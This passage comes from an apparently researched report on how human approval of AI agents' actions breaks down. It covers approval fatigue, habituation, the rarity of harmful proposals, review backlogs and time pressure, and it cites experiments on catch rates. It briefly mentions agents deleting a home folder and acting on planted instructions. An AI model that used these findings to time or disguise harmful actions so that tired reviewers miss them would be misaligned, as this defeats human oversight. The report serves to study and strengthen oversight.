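On these five, supervisors avoided 54% on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the differences between individual designs may be due to chance.

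The supervisors did better because they often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They reported noticing less manipulation, answering "no" to a question about it in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. In signal detection terms, they refused more often but were no better at judging when to refuse. Every site contained a trick, so the study doesn't measure how often this caution would needlessly end tasks on honest websites.

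Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons. Live supervision might be harder, since these participants could pause the recording and had no other work to do.

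### Why the catch rates differ so widely

The catch rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) falls between these results. Participants who judged an assistant's actions one by one approved 40.3% of those that overreached, so they caught about 60%. In an experiment that compared approval-screen designs, reviewers with a conventional prompt caught 45%.

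| Experiment | What people judged | How common harm was | Harm caught or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One command per session | 13.6% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | An assistant's actions | 7 of 18 actions | 59.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Recordings of a browser agent | One trick on every website | 25% to 82% where the agent asked |

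The difference in how common harmful proposals were could alone account for much of the gap. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers a missed harm and a needless refusal equally bad, the best threshold catches about 78% of harmful proposals if 7 of every 18 proposals are harmful, but about 17% if only 1 in 50 is. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. Anthropic's testers were closer to the second case, because someone who saw the dangerous command after 50 ordinary ones had met no harm until then.

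That calculation depends on the stakes. If 1 in 50 actions is dangerous and the reviewer considers a missed harm 49 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold catches 84% of the dangerous actions. A developer who might lose a database should weigh the two this way, but a tester in a disposable environment has little reason to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed and interviewed software practitioners, who said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, as well as on trust, time and fatigue. This suggests that real users with something to lose would catch more than 13.6%, but the evidence is weak. People who say they check risky work carefully may still miss the problem, or may not recognise the work as risky.

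Warnings can also raise the catch rate. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reminded participants at every permission decision to be careful, because the agent might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. That reminder makes sense in a study of what people want to share, but everyday prompts rarely include one, and users would probably stop reading it if it always appeared. A catch rate measured with constant warnings is therefore likely to be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

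Expertise is harder to assess, because Anthropic says almost nothing about its testers' experience. It calls them "professional testers" in the post but "paid developers" in the chart's caption, as Willison reproduces it. Experience matters when the danger lies in a detail. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and instead deleted the user's entire home folder, because `~` is shorthand for that folder in typed commands. An experienced programmer might notice the danger, but a beginner would take `~` for an ordinary file name.

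Visible signs of trouble also help people catch problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people worked with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed the defects that passed, and many were highly confident that nothing was wrong. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Unlike someone at an approval prompt, these participants were reviewing finished work and could run the code to see what happened.

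Anthropic's testers did worse than we would expect by this logic, given that their commands were clearly dangerous. A failed check is flagged, but a dangerous command appears in the same box as the harmless ones before it, so a reviewer has to read it to notice the difference.

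## Why do reviewers look less closely after many approvals?

Approval fatigue could come from several processes, any of which might have produced the fall from 17% to 5% within sessions of Anthropic's test. These processes call for different remedies, because a reviewer who no longer takes in the words on the screen has a different problem from one who has decided, perhaps sensibly, that reading them isn't worth the time.

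### Four explanations

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe habituation as a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. In the theory they use, the brain forms a model of what it has seen and compares each new sight with it. When the two match, the brain suppresses its response without the person noticing. A reviewer who has approved forty boxes headed "Bash command" may therefore recognise the next box without taking in the command inside it. This would happen whether or not the first forty commands were safe.

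Saving effort, by contrast, can be a reasonable response to the agent's record. If a reviewer starts with no idea how often an agent proposes something harmful, then sees *n* harmless proposals in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is harmful is 1/(*n* + 2). That is about 8% after 10 proposals, 2% after 50 and 0.1% after 1,000. If careful reading takes a minute per proposal, the time spent may eventually outweigh the harm prevented. But the estimate assumes that the reviewer would have noticed any earlier harm and that the agent will keep behaving the same way. In the invoice case, the reviewer might never learn that the auditor received raw rows, and even an agent with a perfect record can behave differently after reading a planted instruction.

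False alarms can also teach people to ignore a signal. An approval prompt isn't exactly an alarm, but if a product interrupts users for `npm test` the same way it does for a deletion, even users who don't trust the agent learn that interruptions are usually unimportant.

Finally, people often miss things that rarely appear, even when they are looking for them. By this explanation, reviewers miss harmful proposals because such proposals are rare. The number of prompts matters only because reviewers learn how rare harm is as they see more of them.

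| Explanation | What should reduce care | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same screen many times | A break, or a screen that looks different |
| Reasonable saving of effort | A long record of sound proposals | News of a mistake, or higher stakes |
| Distrust after false alarms | Many prompts about harmless actions | Fewer needless prompts |
| Missing rare targets | A low share of harmful proposals | A higher share of harmful proposals |

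In ordinary use, all four causes grow together. Each harmless proposal shows the reviewer the same screen again, improves the agent's record, adds a needless interruption and makes harm look rarer. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one while holding the others constant.

### What repetition does by itself

Vance and colleagues came close to this by changing only how a warning looked. They first put 15 people in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. The participants looked at security warnings for three seconds each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, while another twenty kept changing, for example by turning red or shaking slightly.

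Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as a warning repeated within a session. Over the week, the average number of points where people's eyes rested fell from 9.1 to 7.4 per image. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it fell more slowly for the changing warnings. Some of the software pictures were new each day, which let the researchers rule out tiredness, since a tired person would respond less to new pictures too. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a sharp drop in the brain's visual response after only the second exposure to a warning.

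Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether people still obey the warning, which a brain scan can't show. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones. They used an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on those four.

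At the start, the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks they rejected 64%. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, compared with 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

That 21-point gap is strong evidence for habituation. Both groups had the same instructions and experienced the same consequences after a wrong "yes", so the gap must come from how the warning looked. The rarity of forbidden permissions can't explain the decline, because 37% of the warnings listed one. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than a developer might see in an hour with a coding agent.

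The students with changing warnings still got worse, though, perhaps partly to save effort. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so a student who installed a forbidden one came to no harm and could conclude that the rule didn't matter much. *Replication: Do We Snooze If We Can't Lose?* (2019) raises a similar objection to earlier work on habituation, in which participants lost almost nothing by ignoring a dialog.

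In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change at once. Anthropic's testers were in much the same position when a dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt.

People can also bring the habit to a screen they have never seen. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Fewer people consented when the dialog asked politely or when its buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. The more it resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. If so, people may not look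 closely at even the first approval prompt they see from an agent, especially if it looks like the notifications they dismiss all day.

### When most warnings are false

People don't ignore every warning they see often. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used records of more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, all from people who had agreed to share usage data. They measured how often users clicked past each kind:

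| Warning | Usually correct? | Ignored in Firefox | Ignored in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | Almost always | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be trying to steal personal information | Almost always | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | Often not | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The identity warning appears when there is a problem with a site's certificate, the digital document that proves who runs the site. An attacker could be impersonating the site, but often the owner has set up the certificate incorrectly, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two. Users ignored this warning far more often than the other two. This is consistent with users distrusting a warning after false alarms, although some of them may have been right to continue.

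Frequency seemed to matter as well. In Chrome, 56% of identity warnings concerned a certificate from an unknown issuer. Users ignored 82% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused only 18% of the warnings, and users ignored 57% of those, about half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue. Alternatively, they suggest that an expired certificate surprises users because the site worked last week, whereas a site with an unknown issuer has always produced a warning.

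Part of the gap between the browsers may come from how warnings were counted. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. That person would ignore one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox but nine of ten (90%) in Chrome, for the same behaviour. Approval rates for agents have the same weakness, since an agent that stops asking after the first "yes" produces fewer approvals than one that keeps asking.

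Ignoring alerts can be more dangerous in hospitals, where an alarm may concern a patient whose condition is getting worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. When many alerts were false or gave staff nothing to act on, staff began to ignore them, and some deliberately switched them off. Staff can ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant explained that staff didn't rely on their system's poor alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved". A company that asked its reviewers whether they were tired of prompts could miss this kind of disengagement.

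*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations for why doctors and nurses might ignore alerts: they receive too many that tell them little, or they respond less to any alert over time. In the records of 112 primary care clinicians, each additional reminder during a visit lowered the likelihood that the clinician would follow a reminder by 30%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient lowered that likelihood by 10%. But clinicians didn't become less likely to follow a newly introduced reminder as the months passed.

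That last result is hard to reconcile with the experiment on students. One possible reason for the difference is that a doctor can still learn something from a reminder about a new patient, even after seeing the same wording many times. If so, reviewers would be more likely to keep paying attention to approval prompts whose content was usually worth knowing.

### Missing what rarely appears

Making a target rare causes people to miss it more often, even when searching is their only task. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up the search sooner.

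Signal detection theory suggests a way to distinguish habituation from the effect of bad proposals being rare. Rarity should raise a reviewer's criterion (c), so the reviewer refuses fewer proposals, both good and bad. Habituation should lower sensitivity (d′), because the reviewer takes in less of what is on the screen.

The drop in Anthropic's test could mean that the testers became worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones (a lower d′), or only that they became more reluctant to object. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If that rate fell from 3% to about 0.5%, their d′ didn't change. Anthropic would need to publish the rate at each stage to show which happened.

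### Four hundred people reviewing agents' code

Experiments lasting an hour or a few weeks may reveal little about coworkers who review an agent's work for months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this longer period in *Habituation at the Gate*, using public GitHub records. On GitHub, a coding agent can open a pull request, a proposal to merge a finished change into a project. A reviewer may approve it, request changes or only comment. Approval is therefore much less common than at a permission prompt, and the reviewer can take hours to decide.

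The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest with the latest:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

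Comments fell by 22%. These figures pool all the reviews, so the busiest reviewers count the most. When each reviewer is weighted equally, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest.

The agents' proposals didn't get shorter over the period, so by that measure they didn't become easier to review. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. Approval of this code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while approval of agents' code rose, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. This comparison is by month because too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds of code to compare each reviewer's approval rates for the two.

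Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the results best. The reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The researchers argue that if these reviewers had merely gained justified trust in the agents, they would have approved more proposals while inspecting them as thoroughly as before.

However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely a reviewer looks, because it also depends on how many faults there are to find. Suppose a reviewer approves 28 of the first 100 proposals and 42 of the last 100, and comments less on the last 100. If the number fit to merge also rose from 28 to 42, the reviewer may have judged every proposal correctly and commented less because the code had fewer faults. If it stayed at 28, the reviewer let in at least 14 bad changes, and may have commented less because they had stopped looking for faults.

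The comparison with human-written code also leaves the cause uncertain. It rules out reviewers becoming more lenient towards all code, but they would also approve more of the agents' code if the agents had improved and the human programmers hadn't. During 2025, makers updated all four of the agents that the researchers analysed separately.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time. Approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date, which seems to be evidence against the idea that approval rose because agents improved. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experience could also improve the code itself, if reviewers learn to give an agent clearer instructions or to assign it only the work it does well.

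The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. To find out whether it was rational, researchers would have to count the faults that surfaced after each merge, or plant faulty code and see whether experienced reviewers catch less of it than they did at the start.

### Do careless reviewers write emptier comments?

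A company might hope to notice habituation earlier from the way reviewers write. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up from September, examined 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or proposed an action.

None of the four measures declined. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of people's reviews and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were about as detailed as before. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers were clicking through with an empty "looks good". It can't show what they failed to notice, since an overlooked fault leaves no comment to measure.

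The researchers did find a change when they used sentence embeddings, which represent each comment as a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings lie close together. Each reviewer's later comments were further from their earlier ones than chance would explain, with an average distance of 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the researchers shuffled the same person's comments. However, different reviewers drifted in different directions, and a person's comments may change because the code or the project has changed.

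The method is a weak way to detect inattentive reviewers. A program using these distances could tell whether a group of five comments came from the first or second half of a reviewer's comments 66% of the time, while always guessing "second half" would have been right 55% of the time. Comments from the second half also aren't necessarily careless. Yu, Liu and Zhang had expected reviewers' wording to change before their approvals did, but the approvals usually shifted first.

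### Watching instead of approving

Someone who stops reading approval prompts may have found another way to supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

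Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent. Experienced users let it work and interrupt when something goes wrong. If they had simply stopped paying attention, we would expect them to interrupt less often.

The reasons people gave for interrupting the agent, which a model classified, make the interruptions look less like a safety check. In the largest group, 32%, people supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had already received enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these reasons concern getting the work done.

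Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. The people who reach 750 sessions aren't a random sample of those who start. Those who dislike leaving an agent alone may quit earlier, which would raise the share of automatic approval among those who remain even if nobody changed their habits.

Watching also protects users only if they have time to react. A person can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but probably not one that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible in a separate sample of about a million calls by agents running on its models, so a late correction may be good enough for most of an agent's work.

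In March, Anthropic gave a less flattering explanation, describing switching prompts off as one way people avoid approval fatigue. Both explanations could be true of the same person, who might tire of the prompts, realise that clicking "yes" achieves nothing, and decide to watch the agent instead. Whether that person is now safer depends on how many harmful actions they stop in time, which the February study doesn't measure. A seeded test could measure this by planting harmful actions in sessions without prompts and counting how often users interrupt before the action would have taken effect.

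## What do time pressure and a backlog do to a reviewer's decisions?

A reviewer can read every proposal carefully and still fall behind, because several agents can work for the same person at once and each new proposal has to wait for the earlier ones to be reviewed. As the backlog grows, the easiest way to shorten it is to read less of each proposal.

### How a backlog forms

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes this situation with two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of proposals that reach the reviewer per hour. The review rate, μ, is the number the reviewer can decide per hour when there is always another one waiting. Dividing λ by μ gives the utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that reviewing takes up. In the simplest model, one person takes proposals in order, and both the gaps between arrivals and the review times vary at random. The average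 time between a proposal's arrival and the reviewer's decision is then

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

As a reviewer runs out of spare time, delays rise slowly at first and then very steeply. If a reviewer can decide on 120 proposals an hour and 60 arrive, proposals take an average of one minute from arrival to decision. With 110 arrivals an hour the average is six minutes, and with 119 it is an hour.

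Hossain and colleagues timed people's decisions in their comparison of approval screens, so the formula can be applied to agents. The table uses their median times in place of averages and an assumed arrival rate of 100 proposals an hour, or one every 36 seconds.

| Screen | Time per decision | Decisions possible per hour | Utilisation | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 16.3 s | 221 | 45% | 30 seconds |
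| Prompt with raw payload | 23.4 s | 154 | 65% | 67 seconds |
| Screen with consequence statement | 33.2 s | 108 | 92% | 7 minutes |
| Trace | 38.6 s | 93 | 107% | Grows without limit |

People took about twice as long with the consequence statement as with the one-line prompt, but a proposal would take 14 times as long to get from arrival to decision. With the trace, proposals would arrive faster than the reviewer could decide on them. After an eight-hour day, about 54 would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 35 minutes for its turn.

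The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. A few very slow decisions can pull the average review time well above the median, and if the average for the consequence statement were 36 seconds instead of 33.2, that queue would also grow without limit. But if every review took exactly 33.2 seconds, the average time in the system would be about four minutes instead of seven, because no unusually slow review would hold up the others.

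The model also assumes that proposals keep coming however long the queue gets. Many agents stop while they wait for an answer, so 20 such agents that each submit one proposal at a time can never have more than 20 waiting. The company then has idle agents instead of a queue that keeps growing. This is safer, but the people whose work has stopped have good reason to ask the reviewer to hurry.

### Better evidence takes longer to read

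Suppose a company wants its agents to wait no more than a minute on average. With 100 proposals an hour, the reviewer would have to decide at a rate of 160 an hour, or one every 22.5 seconds. That is slightly less time than people took with the raw payload and almost 11 seconds less than they took with the consequence statement. A reviewer using the consequence statement would have to cut their time per proposal by about a third, and might well skip the history that makes that screen more informative.

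Adding evidence to an approval screen can therefore create time pressure that stops reviewers from using that evidence. Hossain and colleagues didn't test their screens with a queue or a deadline, so their results don't show how much of the benefit would remain under either.

With the trace, one reviewer would never catch up, but if two share the queue, proposals spend an average of 54 seconds in the system. Halving the number of proposals also lets one reviewer keep up, with an average of 83 seconds.

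Chemical plants and refineries have long set limits on how often a control system should interrupt its operator. EEMUA 191, an alarm system guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, rates alarm frequencies in normal operation. One alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, one every two minutes is probably too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. The International Society of Automation's standard, ISA-18.2, gives similar figures. About six alarms an hour is likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. The standard defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

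At 100 proposals an hour, a reviewer gets nearly 17 every ten minutes, which would be a permanent flood by that standard. But an operator may have to find the cause of an alarm and adjust the plant, while a reviewer only has to say yes or no. At 12 proposals an hour, even the trace would take less than eight minutes of each hour. The limit is probably too strict for someone whose only job is to review, and better suited to a programmer who answers prompts between other tasks.

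### What people do when they have to hurry

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues) summarises how people cope with too little time. They work faster, drop the details that seem least important, or ignore some of the information. They may also stick to one method even if it isn't the best. In the invoice case, a hurried reviewer might still check the auditor's address, which is obviously important, but skip the line about where report.csv came from.

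In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a task close to an approval prompt. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a computer's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. A more transparent display didn't reduce the harm from the shorter deadline, but it did make participants more accurate, so better displays may still help people in a rush.

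Hurried people can also become more likely to follow bad advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles about choosing a medicine for a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and an inferior or wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw a timer showing a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. The numbers turned red when the time ran out, but nothing else happened.

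Even this mild pressure had a large effect on people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start. Their average time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds, and the share of inferior or wrong recommendations they followed rose from 41% to 59%. Their accuracy score fell only from 77% to 74%, so the effect would have been hard to detect from overall accuracy alone.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between timed and untimed blocks. People followed 51% of bad recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, which would have hidden some of its effect. If reviewers do the same, they could keep making careless decisions after a busy period ends.

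It also matters when people see the advice. In the larger experiment, some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. For them, the timer caused a smaller increase in the share of bad recommendations they followed, from 36% to 44%. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 9 or 4.5 seconds. The shorter time made their decisions worse, and a computer's advice reduced this effect only if it came after the person's own assessment.

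Time pressure can even make people follow advice less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people answered a question, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer for that last step, and they tended to keep their first answer. A simple explanation for both kinds of result is that hurried people stay with the answer they already have, which in this experiment was their own. At an approval prompt, the reviewer starts from the agent's proposal, so hurrying would favour approval.

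### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Experts also rely on a machine's advice when they hurry, although the evidence that this leads to more mistakes is mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half had over 15 years of experience. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In both sessions, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

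| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI's estimate | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its estimate) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers overturned in favour of a wrong AI estimate | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

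For the count of overturned answers, an estimate of the share of tumour cells was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share. One type of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells.

The countdown made people rely on the AI more, but it didn't make them abandon correct answers more often. When people did abandon a correct answer, their errors were larger on average under the countdown, but the evidence for this difference is weak because the errors varied widely and each group had only 19 cases. Some of these 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. Overall, people's estimates were closer to the truth with the AI's help, even under the countdown.

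Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because they are being timed. A reviewer with 50 proposals waiting can still choose to spend five minutes on one at the expense of the others, which a countdown does not allow.

### When hurrying does no harm

If a machine is nearly always right, people may do better by trusting it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes research by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable machine's recommendations and did worse than the machine would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the recommendations and did at least as well as the machine.

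Boussemart and colleagues found something similar when they asked 16 people, mostly students, to assign missiles to missions. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities and left them 90 seconds to change the plan. Time pressure doubled the odds that they would make more use of an automatic planner, but did not significantly affect the quality of their plans. The best plan under pressure came from a participant who considered the computer's solution good enough and then improved one pair of assignments. Others said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been too rushed to think of it.

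This strategy works when the aim is a good average result. But a reviewer's job is to catch the rare harmful proposal, and relying more on a usually reliable agent undermines that job.

Time pressure may also weaken people's sense of responsibility, though perhaps only slightly. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether a drone should attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at an average of 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with four seconds. Advice from an AI system had a larger effect, lowering the rating from 75.2 to 69.1. The researchers reported that neither time pressure nor AI advice affected how often participants attacked, so feeling less responsible may have made little difference to their decisions.

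### Speed and mistakes in radiology

Radiologists, like reviewers, have to find problems in material that often contains none. Health Imaging describes a study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues in which five radiologists read sets of 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They had major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

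Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts when they made an error, compared with 34.1 on shifts without one. A heavier workload could make an error more likely on each scan, but a shift with more scans also has more chances for an error, even if every scan gets the same care.

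Comparing types of error partly avoids this problem. Errors in which the radiologist failed to see something happened on shifts averaging 49.5 scans, compared with 43.3 for errors in interpreting what was there. If a heavy workload mainly affects what people notice, it would be especially bad for a reviewer who has to spot one line in a long trace.

Other evidence suggests that speed matters less. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to contribute less to errors than other human and technical factors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment, because a radiologist may work quickly without feeling rushed when the scan is simple or they have had long practice. Muroff and Berlin warn, in a review summarised by Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more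 mistakes?*, that many studies of the subject rely on a few radiologists reading a small number of scans. The experiment with five radiologists has the same weakness, but it tests what happens when someone else sets the pace.

### The answer that takes the least work

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual US patent examiners through a series of promotions that each reduced their time per application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

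A promotion also changes an examiner's status and experience, so shorter reviews may not explain the whole increase. But the additional patents were of lower quality, as we would expect if examiners were missing reasons to refuse. Granting a patent takes less work than rejecting an application, because an examiner who rejects one has to find those reasons, often by searching through earlier inventions, and write them down.

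Refusing a claim was the quicker option for doctors at the health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) that software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting and said the system helps it pay doctors faster.

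A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim is mostly signing off on a decision the software has already made. Doctors didn't need a countdown to work this fast, because the company let them approve the software's refusals without opening the patients' files.

In both cases, people gave the answer that took the least work, which was "yes" for the examiners and "no" for the doctors. At an approval prompt, both answers may take one click, but a refusal often means explaining the problem to the agent and reviewing another attempt. A reviewer with a long queue therefore has a reason to approve. A company that demands a written report after every refusal, like the one Sterz and colleagues describe, strengthens that reason.

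### Ten seconds to veto a missile launch

Any review deadline needs a rule for what happens when it passes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two such rules in the US Army's Patriot missile system. The system fires only if an operator approves in its semi-automatic mode (management by consent), but fires unless an operator stops it in its automatic mode (management by exception).

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, and that their displays were confusing and often incorrect. Letting the ten seconds pass had the same effect as approving the decision to fire.

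Besides the time limit, Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, blames short training, repetitive drills and a culture of trusting the system without question. A general described the crews' work to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The crews had little to do for long periods and then had to understand a dangerous situation almost immediately.

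After the first shootdown, commanders tried to add a second check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made them ready. Then the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the order also allowed the system to fire. A launcher fired at the false target, and the missile hit the F-18 instead.

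The officer had made a decision without knowing what it would set off. A reviewer could do the same with an agent by clicking "Continue" to see the next step, if the software treated the click as approval. In an emergency, the reviewer may not have time to discover the misunderstanding.

### What should happen when nobody answers?

The designer of an approval prompt can choose among four rules for a request that nobody answers in time:

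| Rule | What happens to the invoice email | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent drops it | Harmless work is lost too |
| Wait | It stays pending until someone answers | The agent stands idle and the backlog remains |
| Escalate | Another person receives the request | That person may be just as busy and know less about the task |
| Proceed | The agent sends it | The auditor receives the raw rows |

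The queue model gives a rough idea of how often the rule would apply. The share of proposals still undecided after a time *t* is

share undecided = e^(−(μ − λ) × *t*)

At 100 proposals an hour, about a quarter would still be undecided after ten minutes with the consequence statement, and practically none with the one-line prompt. These figures are for a queue that keeps late proposals. If the software removed them, the queue would be shorter and fewer proposals would expire.

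If a quarter of the proposals expired and the agent went ahead with them, a reviewer who would otherwise catch eight out of ten harmful proposals would stop only about six. More careful reading could lower that number, because it would slow down the queue and let more proposals expire. If the software refused expired proposals instead, none of them could cause harm, but it would also refuse a quarter of the harmless ones.

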